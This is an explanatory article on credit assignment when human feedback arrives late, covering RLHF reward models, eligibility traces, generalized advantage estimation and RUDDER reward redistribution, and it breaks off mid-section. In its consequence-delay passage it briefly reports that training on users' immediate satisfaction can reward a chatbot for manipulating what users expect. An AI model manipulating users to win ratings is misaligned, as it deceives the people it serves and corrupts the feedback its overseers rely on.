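# Learning from late human feedback: reward models and credit assignment over episodes

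## What does it mean for feedback to arrive late?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward, without being shown the right answer. The training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is simplest when each score immediately follows the behaviour that earned it, but scores often come later. In chess, the result comes only after dozens of moves. A language model may write a long series of messages before anyone judges the result, and the judgement may take days to reach the people who train the model.

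The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each earlier action contributed to a later outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Sutton devoted his doctoral thesis to it, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). Researchers have since developed many methods for the problem and tested them mostly in games and small simulations. It is much less clear how well those methods carry over to language models that learn from human judgement.

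Suppose a broadband company uses a language model as a support assistant. In one conversation, the assistant writes 20 messages, or turns. At turn 3, it wrongly tells the customer that she can cancel her old contract for free. The other 19 turns are correct and polite, and she leaves satisfied. Ten days later, she receives a bill for the exit fee. Four days after that, in a survey, she rates the conversation 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company wants the assistant to stop giving that advice, but it has only the transcript and her rating to work from.

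### States, actions and returns

The program that learns is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step the agent is in some *state* and takes an *action*, and the environment then returns a reward, which may well be zero, and a new state. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, a state should include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For the support assistant, the state is roughly the whole conversation so far, and the action is its next message. A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Here the language model is the policy. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, in this case the 20-turn conversation, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states and actions.

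The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. Often later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If the customer's 0.3 enters as a reward after turn 20, it counts towards the return from turn 3 with a weight of γ to the power 17. That weight is 0.84 when γ = 0.99 but only 0.17 when γ = 0.9. A discount that has little effect over a few steps can therefore make a late score count for very little in the return from an early mistake. The two-week delay does not change the weight, because steps are stages of decision and need not correspond to any fixed amount of real time.

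A *value function* is a prediction of the return still to come from a given state, if the agent goes on following its present policy. Value and reward can differ. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent moves at random on a small grid, and any move out of a certain square earns 10 points at once. The value of that square is only 8.8, because the move lands the agent near an edge where it is likely to run up penalties. An *action value* is the same kind of prediction for a state and a particular first action. Subtracting the value of the state from the action value gives the *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state:

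$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$$

Suppose conversations with the correct advice at turn 3 end with an average rating of 0.9, those with the wrong advice end with 0.3, and the assistant gives the wrong advice one time in three. Without discounting, the value of the state just before turn 3 is two thirds of 0.9 plus one third of 0.3, or 0.7. The wrong advice therefore has an advantage of −0.4, and the correct advice has an advantage of +0.2. After the wrong advice, another courteous message at turn 15 leaves the expected rating at 0.3, so its advantage is zero. Given these numbers, a training procedure could make the wrong advice rarer without changing the rest of the conversation, but it has to estimate them from ratings.

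Advantage is also only one possible definition of "credit". Pignatelli and colleagues find several others in use, and no agreed definition. They illustrate the problem with a toy example in which the first action alone determines the outcome. Every later action is optimal, because no alternative would do better, but none of them affects the outcome.

### Human judgement as a reward

The rules of chess determine the reward, but no one can write down a comparable rule for a helpful answer, so developers learn a reward from people's judgments through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they ask people to compare outputs and use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how a person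 would score an output. Third, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 100,000 comparisons for the second and 100,000 prompts for the third.

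Comparisons are not scores, and developers need a way from one to the other. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which Lambert's course slides, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, call the backbone of reward modelling. If the reward model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

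With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives 0.73. It gives the same for 12 and 11, since only the difference matters, and equal scores give 0.5. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

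*RENEW* (2026) states the formula for pairs of trajectory segments, so people can compare things longer than a single answer, up to whole trajectories. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the formula can express only preferences that fit on one scale, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C has to prefer A to C. The RLHF Book slides also object that people's preferences drift during and after labelling, which bears directly on late feedback.

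RLHF usually avoids much of the credit assignment problem by treating the whole response as one action. Lambert describes this set-up as a bandit problem, in which each prompt gets one response and one score, with no next state and no discounting. Because the episode has only one action, there is no need to divide credit between actions, though it is still unclear which words in the response earned the score. The support conversation is different because it has 20 actions, and what the assistant writes at turn 3 shapes what the customer asks next.

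### Four kinds of lateness

People use "delayed feedback" for at least four different things. The support conversation suffers from three of them.

An *end-of-episode reward* is a single reward or judgement given for a whole episode after it ends. Designers often choose it on purpose. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earns points for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. The drawback is that many different step-by-step explanations fit the same outcome, as *SpikeCredit* (2026) notes. If each of the assistant's 20 turns can be either good or bad, there are just over a million possible patterns. A rating of 0.3 fits a conversation in which only turn 3 was wrong as well as it fits one in which turn 3 was fine and turn 12 was curt.

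During training, the signal weakens as it passes back through the episode and barely affects the early steps. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms at the time could get stuck under such rewards. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, most credit assignment methods also rely on recency. The classic example is eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent states or actions. A strong bias towards recent steps would put most of the blame for the 0.3 on the assistant's goodbye at turn 20. It would be just as hard to tell which turn earned the 0.3 if the customer had typed it one second after the goodbye instead of two weeks later.

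*Reaction delay* is the time, seconds or less, between an action and a watching person's response to it. It matters when someone gives feedback while the agent is still acting. If a robot takes ten actions a second and its trainer needs 0.6 seconds to notice a mistake and press a button, the robot has taken six more actions by the time of the press. A program that attaches the press to the latest action then punishes the wrong one. The customer's survey doesn't have this problem, because it rates the whole conversation rather than a single turn. But if a supervisor watching the chat live presses a "bad answer" button for turn 3 just after turn 4 appears, the system records her correct judgement against turn 4.

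*Consequence delay* is the time before the person judging an action can see its results. When the chat ended, the customer had no reason to doubt what she had read, and she might well have given it a misleading 0.9. If everyone rates on the spot, wrong advice scores as well as correct advice, and training does not correct it. Where the wrong answer is more welcome, it scores higher, and training pushes in the wrong direction. According to *RLHS* (2025), the schemes then known for training consultancy chatbots relied on users' immediate satisfaction and ignored whether their decisions turned out well, which can also reward a chatbot for manipulating what users expect to happen. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) finds that RLHF generally makes the same assumption, that people can evaluate an output immediately and that their verdict will hold.

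*Arrival delay* is the hours, days or weeks before a judgement reaches the training system. The model may have changed by then. Even a short delay can cause trouble, because proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that developers typically use for RLHF, assumes that the score is available when the update happens. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) gives the examples of slow panels of automated judges and queues for human review, which can return a score several training updates after the model produced the output.

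In the support case, the rating arrives two weeks late. Suppose the company has retrained the assistant in the meantime, and it now gives the wrong advice one time in six instead of one in three. The 0.3 is still a fair rating of the old conversation, but advantages are relative to a policy, and the policy has changed. The value of the state before turn 3 is now 0.8, so the wrong advice has an advantage of −0.5 instead of −0.4, and the correct advice has +0.1 instead of +0.2. An update that uses the old advantages is the wrong size for the new model. If the new version handles cancellations entirely differently, it may never reach that state again, and the rating would then be of little use for training it.

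Consequence delay and arrival delay tend to occur together, because the bill takes ten days to come and training continues in the meantime, but they are separate problems. A reviewer who knew the company's contract terms could have caught the error on the day of the chat. If her verdict then sat in a queue for two weeks, all of the delay would be arrival delay. A customer who rates the chat before the bill comes causes no arrival delay, but her rating is wrong. The company therefore faces a trade-off, since waiting longer gives it a better-informed judgement of an older model.

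### Few judgements are a different problem from late ones

*Sparsity* means that people judge only a few of the episodes. If the assistant holds 10,000 conversations a month and 2 per cent of customers answer the survey, the company gets only 200 ratings, however promptly they arrive. Pignatelli and colleagues say the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones, but they use "sparse" differently, for tasks in which actions rarely affect the outcome, for instance because only one narrow sequence of moves reaches the goal.

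Collecting more ratings is the obvious way to fix sparsity, and it also helps with end-of-episode rewards. If the company averages the ratings that followed each kind of advice, the averages converge to the true action values as the number of conversations grows. The gap between 0.9 and 0.3 would emerge even though no customer mentioned turn 3, provided that the two groups of conversations were otherwise alike. More data doesn't fix the other kinds of lateness. If a thousand button presses each come one turn late, the company becomes more confident that turn 4 was bad. If a thousand customers rate the wrong advice 0.9 on the spot, the company becomes more confident that the advice is excellent. Collecting more two-week-old ratings gives the company more precise estimates for a model it no longer runs.

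Smaller mistakes take more ratings to detect by averaging. Suppose the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.25. A handful of conversations of each kind is then enough to reveal a gap of 0.6, but detecting a fault that lowers the rating by 0.05 takes about 400 of each kind, by a standard calculation. At 200 ratings a month, the company would need at least four months to collect them, and it would probably have retrained the assistant several times by then.

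## How do eligibility traces carry a late reward back to earlier actions?

Comparing average ratings for each kind of advice uses only the final score of each conversation. Classical reinforcement learning methods use more of the episode by learning a value function, an estimate V(s) of each state's value that they correct based on what happens next. They differ in how long they wait before correcting an estimate and in how many earlier states' estimates they correct at once.

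### Waiting for the outcome, or correcting at every step

*Monte Carlo learning* waits until the episode is over. It then takes the return that followed each state and moves that state's estimate part of the way towards it:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(S_t)\,]$$

The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. If α is 0.5, an estimate of 0.7 followed by a return of 0.3 becomes 0.5.

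*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, starts before the outcome is known. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already used the idea, but people understood it poorly until Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proved that it converges in some special cases. After a single step the agent has a reward in hand and knows which state came next, so it can make a slightly better-informed estimate of the return than it had a moment before. The gap between the new estimate and the old one is the prediction error, or TD error:

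$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

The simplest version, one-step TD or TD(0), uses this error to correct only the state that the agent has just left:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Suppose an agent always walks through five states in order and gets a reward of 1 on leaving the fifth. There are no other rewards and no discounting, all the estimates start at zero, and α is 0.5. The return from every state is 1, so one episode of Monte Carlo learning raises all five estimates to 0.5. In one-step TD, the first four steps have zero error because they give no reward and lead from one estimate of zero to another. Only the last step has an error, of 1, so only the fifth estimate rises, to 0.5.

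In the second episode, the fourth state's estimate rises to 0.25, because that state now leads to one with an estimate of 0.5. The reward's effect moves back one state per episode, so the first state's estimate stays at zero until the fifth episode, when it rises to only 0.03.

### The fading trace

TD(λ) speeds this up by keeping a number for every state, its *eligibility trace*, which records how recently the agent was there. At each step all the traces shrink by a factor of γλ, and the trace of the current state goes up by 1:

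$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s = S_t]$$

Each prediction error then corrects every state at once, in proportion to its trace:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, the traces when the agent leaves the fifth state are 1 for that state and 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656 for the ones before it. The error of 1 reaches all five:

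| Estimate after one episode | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.9 | 0.328 | 0.3645 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo behaviour. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so the algorithm keeps a trace for each weight instead. At every step, it adds to each trace the gradient of the current value estimate, which is how much that estimate would change if the weight changed slightly.

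The fading hardly matters over five steps. Over 100 steps, a trace with λ = 0.9 shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the reward of 1 would raise the estimate of a state that far back by about 0.000013. With λ = 0.99, the trace would be about 0.37 after 100 steps.

### Why looking forward and looking back agree

The trace looks like a rule of thumb, but it has an exact justification. Instead of asking where to send an error, one can stand at a state and ask what its estimate should move towards. One answer is the *n-step return*, which counts n actual rewards and then fills in the rest with an estimate:

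$$G_{t:t+n} = \gamma^n V(S_{t+n}) + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma^{k-1}R_{t+k}$$

With n = 1 this is the target of one-step TD. If n reaches past the end of the episode, it is the ordinary return. The *λ-return* is a weighted average of all of them:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}\,G_{t:t+n}$$

With λ = 0.9, the one-step return has a weight of 10 per cent, the two-step return 9 per cent, and so on. From the first of the five states, the first four returns are zero and all the longer ones are 1, with a combined weight of 0.9 to the power 4, or 0.656. Half of that is 0.328, as in the table.

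The agreement holds in general. The difference between an n-step return and V(S_t) is the sum of the next n prediction errors, suitably discounted, because each error adds a value estimate that the following error subtracts again. The error that comes k steps later is therefore part of every n-step return with n greater than k, and the weights of those returns add up to λ to the power k. So

$$G_t^{\lambda} - V(S_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

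The factor in front of each error equals what remains of the trace of S_t when that error arrives. The *forward view* adds up all the later errors for one state, while the *backward view* spreads one error over all the earlier states. Over a whole episode, the two are the same sum in a different order, and *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020) writes this out for λ = 1. In practice, though, forward-view algorithms have to wait for the end of the episode, while backward-view algorithms rely only on the past and can learn during it, as *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) explains.

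The equality is exact only if the value estimates stay fixed until the episode ends, but TD(λ) changes them during the episode. Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, compare TD(λ) with the forward version on a random walk over 19 states. They find almost no difference at well-chosen step sizes, but TD(λ) does much worse when the step size is too large. A modified trace removes the discrepancy for value functions that are linear in their weights, but needs about 50 per cent more computation per step. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) points out that a given forward view may have no efficient backward version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) proves that the total forward and backward updates are equal for a family of TD methods designed to remain stable with neural networks.

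### From value estimates to a better policy

A value function only predicts. To change what the agent does, *policy gradient* methods adjust the parameters of the policy so that each action becomes more likely if its estimated advantage Â is positive and less likely if it is negative:

$$\text{change in parameters} \;\propto\; \sum_t \hat{A}_t\,\nabla \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)$$

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. The hard part is estimating the advantage, and the prediction error δ provides a first estimate. If V is exactly right, R + γV(next state) equals the action value q on average, so δ averages q − v, the definition of the advantage. Errors in V carry over into the estimate.

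Adding further errors makes the estimate depend less on V. The k-step version is

$$\hat{A}^{(k)}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1}$$

which equals k actual rewards plus a discounted estimate of the rest, minus V(S_t). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average these over all k with the weights of the λ-return. The counting is the same as before and gives

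$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

This is *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), in effect the λ-return minus the value estimate. The paper that named it acknowledges that the formula was older, but analyses it for a wider class of algorithms and uses it to train neural networks that made simulated two-legged and four-legged robots run. PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, also commonly uses GAE to estimate advantages. The backward view applies here too. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a fading trace of the terms ∇ log π and multiplies it by each new prediction error.

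In the support conversation, GAE can identify the mistake if the value function is good. The predicted rating is 0.7 before turn 3, falls to 0.3 after the wrong advice, and stays there until the customer gives her rating of 0.3. The only prediction error in the episode is therefore the −0.4 at turn 3, two weeks before the rating exists. The update still has to wait, since a value function can learn to predict ratings only from earlier ones. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, turn 3 gets −0.4, which is its true advantage, and every later turn gets zero. Turns 1 and 2 get −0.324 and −0.36 only because they came before the error. Over many conversations, these effects on the earlier turns cancel out, since the correct advice gives an error of +0.2 and is twice as common.

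### Bias and variance

The undeserved blame on turns 1 and 2 is an example of *variance*, the scatter of an estimate around its average. *Bias* is an error in the average itself, and no amount of data removes it while the method stays the same. Monte Carlo returns have no bias, but they contain everything random that happened after the state in question. The variance of the return after taking action a in state s is

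$$\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a] = \mathrm{Var}[R \mid s,a] + \gamma^2\Big(\mathrm{Var}[q(s',a') \mid s,a] + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[G' \mid s',a']\big]\Big)$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and G′ is the return from there. The last term passes all later randomness back to the present step. One-step TD replaces G′ with a fixed estimate, so that term disappears, but any error in the estimate comes in instead.

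Accepting some bias can help when data are scarce. Sutton and Barto give the example of eight short episodes with two states, A and B. Seven begin in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with 0. The eighth begins in A, moves to B without a reward, and ends with 0. Six of the eight visits to B earned a reward of 1, so Monte Carlo and TD learning both value B at 0.75. Monte Carlo values A at 0, because the only episode from A earned no reward. TD learning, if it goes over the same data until its estimates settle, values A at 0.75, because A led to B. The TD estimate is the better forecast if what happens after B doesn't depend on what came before it. In a conversation, that condition holds if the state includes everything relevant, which is more likely when the state is the full transcript.

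Intermediate values of λ usually work best in practice. On the 19-state random walk, they did better than both λ = 0 and λ = 1, and Sutton and Barto report that λ = 1 is often the worst choice. The discount factor γ can also reduce variance, but Schulman and colleagues show that γ below 1 biases the estimate of the undiscounted objective even if the value function is perfect, while λ below 1 does so only if the value function is inaccurate. In their experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

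### What longer delays do to each method

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that splits a late reward into earlier ones, and proves a result about how delay affects each side of this trade-off.

The result for TD learning assumes that all action values start at zero, that the only reward comes at the end, and that the step size α is fixed and below 1. An action i steps before the last one then gets its first update i episodes after the last action does, and that update equals the reward times α to the power i + 1. Traces avoid this lag, but with λ below 1 they shrink the reward by a factor of γλ for every step back, provided the agent does not return to the same state. Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the reward's delay.

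The calculation does not fully support that conclusion, because it gives the size of the first update, not the time until the estimate is good. In a row of 100 states with a step size of 0.5, one-step TD first raises the estimate of the first state by about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Yet that estimate reaches 0.5 in episode 199, because later updates are far larger. The paper applies the exponential claim to agents whose paths vary at random. For an agent that always takes the same path with a fixed step size, it describes the slowdown as "superquadratic".

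Even then, the slowdown can be less than exponential. In one of the paper's tasks, only the first action affects the expected reward, and random moves afterwards add noise. Q-learning with traces, a TD method for action values, needed about 66,000 episodes to solve the task with a delay of 10 steps, 172,000 with 20 and 467,000 with 40. Each doubling of the delay multiplied the number of episodes by about 2.6 or 2.7, whereas exponential growth would have made the second factor much larger than the first. Monte Carlo learning needed fewer episodes at every delay, with 11,000 for 10 steps and 57,000 for 40.

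The theorem about Monte Carlo learning concerns variance. It assumes that the states at each time step are separate from those at other steps, that the links between one step and the next are random, and that there is no discounting. If one state late in the episode has a random reward, the noise affects the return from every state that can lead to it. If each state has c predecessors on average, the number of affected states grows at first like c to the power of the delay. With two predecessors each, about 1,000 states are affected ten steps back. Once the noise has reached most of the states at a given step, the total grows only linearly. In a small grid world with delays of 5 to 30 steps, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that the number of state–action pairs with variance above a set threshold grew exponentially.

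The theorem gives the number of affected states, but not how much the noise affects each one. The noise affects an early state in proportion to that state's chance of reaching the noisy state, which may be tiny. Human ratings are a harder case because the noise is present however the episode ends. If the customers' ratings vary, the Monte Carlo return from each of the 20 turns includes all of that variation.

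### Credit by recency

A trace records when the agent was in a state, but not whether what it did there mattered. If the support company's value function is still untrained and predicts 0.7 at every turn, the wrong advice at turn 3 produces no error because the prediction doesn't change. The only error, −0.4, comes when the rating arrives after turn 20. With λ = 0.9, the goodbye at turn 20 gets the full −0.4, and the wrong advice, 17 steps earlier, gets −0.067.

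With enough conversations, the blame on the goodbye cancels out, because goodbyes follow good and bad advice alike. But the signal from turn 3 is still only a sixth of its proper size, while the noise on the last turns is not reduced. An accurate value function would fix this, but it has to be learned from the same late ratings.

Schulman and colleagues define a quantity that does measure whether an action mattered. Their *response function* is the difference that an action makes to the expected reward l steps later:

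$$\chi(l; s, a) = \mathrm{E}[R_{t+l+1} \mid s, a] - \mathrm{E}[R_{t+l+1} \mid s]$$

For the wrong advice it is zero until the last step, where it is −0.4, and for the goodbye it is zero throughout. A trace fades at the same rate in both cases.

Still, there are good reasons to favour recent states. Daley and Machado (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove that any return estimate that weights recent experience more heavily converges to the correct value function, and that its variance stays bounded even in the worst case. They also construct an example in which a TD method without this weighting diverges, even though it stores a separate value for every state and learns from its own policy's data. Such guarantees are harder to get with old ratings, because those come from an earlier policy. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations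 with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves convergence for one TD method with traces in that setting, where reweighting the old data can make the traces grow without bound.

These results describe where the estimates end up, but neural networks can distort the estimates during training. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) compares two ten-step trajectories. The first gives a reward of 2 at every step, for a total of 20. The second gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps, for a total of 16. Networks trained with traces systematically overestimated the second, because one large reward can shift the weights further than many small ones together.

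## Can one late reward be split into useful earlier rewards?

Eligibility traces spread the effect of a late reward over earlier states, but the reward stays at the end. *Reward redistribution* replaces it with smaller rewards along the episode that add up to the same total. Ideally, each smaller reward falls on the step where the outcome changed. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the new rewards as if the task had produced them. The best-known method is RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards), which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced alongside their theorems on delay.

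### How RUDDER splits a reward

RUDDER trains an LSTM (long short-term memory) network on finished episodes to predict their returns. The network reads an episode one step at a time, keeps a memory of what it has read, and predicts the whole episode's return after every step. The change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step.

Suppose an episode has five steps and a final reward of 1. The prediction before the first step counts as zero.

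| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.9 | |
| New reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The five new rewards add up to the last prediction, 0.9, because every earlier prediction is added once and subtracted once. The true return was 1, so RUDDER adds a correction of 0.1 after the last step. This correction makes the total match the true return however bad the predictions are. If the network had learned nothing and always predicted 0.5, the first step would get 0.5 in every episode, and the difference between a good episode and a bad one would still arrive at the end.

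In the support conversation, a well-trained network would predict a rating of 0.7 after turns 1 and 2, and 0.3 from turn 3 onwards. The first turn would get 0.7, as it does in every conversation, the wrong advice in turn 3 would get −0.4, and all other turns would get zero. With an accurate value function, the prediction error at turn 3 would also be −0.4. The main difference between the methods is that TD learning corrects each estimate largely towards the next one, while RUDDER fits its predictions directly to the final returns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe this as turning reinforcement learning into pattern recognition, which deep networks are good at. RUDDER also stores episodes with surprising returns and trains on them more often.

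The split also keeps some of the rating noise out of the rewards for early turns. If this customer is in a bad mood and gives 0.25 instead of 0.3, the missing 0.05 goes into the correction, and turn 3 still gets −0.4. In Monte Carlo learning, the same 0.05 would lower the return from each of the 20 turns. RUDDER still needs data, though, because the network learns its predictions from the same noisy ratings.

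### Why the best policy stays the same

Changing the rewards could change what the agent learns to do. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore define *return-equivalence*. Two decision problems are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both:

$$\tilde v_0^{\pi} = v_0^{\pi} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

They are *strictly* return-equivalent if every episode also has the same expected return in both. Redistribution meets this stricter condition because it moves reward within an episode without changing the total. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, so redistribution doesn't change which policy is best.

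The argument assumes no discounting. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts six times as much at turn 3 as at turn 20, so moving it changes the return. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) proposes moving reward to the events that explain an outcome, and then to the events that explain those. The total stays the same, but if the learning algorithm then discounts the new rewards, return-equivalence no longer guarantees the same best policy.

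### Which split is best?

Return-equivalence permits useless splits. One could leave the whole reward at the end, or give turn 9 an extra 5 points and take them back at turn 10. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution *optimal* if, after any action, the rewards still to come add up to zero on average. They consider rewards that depend on the current state and action and the previous ones, and prove that such a redistribution is optimal exactly when each reward is, on average, the difference between consecutive action values in the original problem:

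$$\text{average reward for step } t \;=\; q_t - q_{t-1}$$

Here q_t is the original action value of the state and action at step t. This works because the intermediate action values cancel when the rewards up to step t are summed, leaving q_t. That is the expected return for the whole episode, so the expected future reward is zero.

An agent with such rewards can compare actions by averaging the immediate reward for each state and action, without looking ahead. In the support conversation, these averages are −0.4 for the wrong advice and +0.2 for the correct advice, which equal the advantages of those two actions.

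In practice nobody knows the action values, so the method uses the network's predictions instead. The action values also change with the policy, so the network has to keep adjusting as the policy improves. Its mistakes can matter even when the earlier rewards add up to the right total. Suppose it wrongly raises its prediction by 0.2 at turn 9 and lowers it again at turn 10. The best policy is unchanged, but an algorithm that looks only at immediate rewards will reinforce whatever the assistant wrote at turn 9. To correct for this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues offer variants that also estimate the remaining rewards or use eligibility traces. They acknowledge that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove.

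### Potential-based reward shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had found a safe way to add rewards in 1999. In *potential-based reward shaping*, the designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In a maze, the potential could be minus the distance to the exit. Without discounting, an agent that walks in a circle gains no extra reward overall, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the last potential minus the first. If both are zero, the return is unchanged, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat shaping as a special case of reward redistribution. They object that shaping leaves the original reward in place, so learning from a late reward can still be very slow.

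How far that objection holds depends on the potential. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies shaping to a language model's conversations. Each turn receives the change in potential, and the last turn receives the outcome minus the credit already assigned. Suppose the potential in the support conversation were the correct expected rating, so 0.7 after turns 1 and 2, 0.3 after turn 3, and zero once the conversation is over. Turn 3 would then receive −0.4, and turn 20 would receive 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, as with a well-trained RUDDER. If the potential were zero throughout, turn 20 would receive the entire 0.3. A good potential is hard to find. In classical shaping the designer fixes it in advance, while RUDDER learns its predictions from returns and revises them.

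### How well RUDDER works

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks, each of which they designed to expose a weakness in a rival approach.

The first task targets TD learning. An agent on a 31-by-31 grid can visit a bomb to defuse it, which has a 50% chance of earning 1,000 points at the end of the episode. The agent immediately loses points for every step towards the bomb and gains points for every step away, so it has to learn that the late reward is worth the lost points.

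The second task is meant to be hard for Monte Carlo learning, though Q-learning with traces needed even more episodes on it. The agent chooses one of two branches of a tree and then moves at random, and every node it visits adds to the final reward.

In the third task, aimed at reward shaping, only the first two of 20 moves matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later.

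Over 100 runs, the researchers counted how many episodes each method needed to reach 90 per cent of the best possible expected return. RUDDER needed significantly fewer than all its competitors on all three tasks, and its lead grew with the delay. The comparison doesn't include the computing time needed to train RUDDER's LSTM.

Learning even a single decision can take many episodes. In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, Selvakumar (2026) ran RUDDER on a task in which an agent decides whether to repair a watch and sees the financial result 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, RUDDER took between 1,603 and 10,936 episodes to learn the decision, with a median of 2,829. At 200 ratings a month, the support company would need 14 months to collect the median number. Selvakumar's method, which uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions affect, took 1,532 episodes on average,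 compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. However, the test needs a small state that the agent can observe completely.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also added RUDDER to PPO and compared it with PPO without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. The baseline already used GAE and RUDDER's exploration method, and the researchers had tuned the shared settings for the baseline. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29, and the baseline did better on the rest. These margins are modest. If a coin toss decided every game, RUDDER would win at least 32 of 52 about one time in 16, and at least 29 about one time in four.

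The differences were much larger on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | Delayed event | Delay in frames | RUDDER | PPO baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Striking pins | 200 | 192 | 56 |
| Solaris | Navigating the map | 122 | 1,827 | 616 |
| Venture | Finding treasure | 150 | 1,350 | 820 |
| Seaquest | Collecting divers | 272 | 4,770 | 1,616 |

The scores are averages over three random seeds with ten trials each. The delay is the time from the first related action to the reward. In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the moments when the player steers the ball and the ball hits the pins. The researchers cut episodes into chunks of 500 frames to keep training manageable, and all four delays fit within one chunk.

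### Fitting a reward for each step

Many later methods drop RUDDER's running prediction and look for a fixed reward for every state and action, such that the rewards in each episode add up to its score. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies the simplest version, motivated by human feedback. A single score for a whole episode is much easier to get from people than a score for every moment. Someone asked to score every moment of a self-driving car's journey might refuse or take too long, and users may become more negative about a product the more often it asks for their opinion.

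Each scored episode then gives one equation, with the unknown step rewards on one side and the score on the other. *Least squares* picks the rewards that minimise the squared errors over all episodes:

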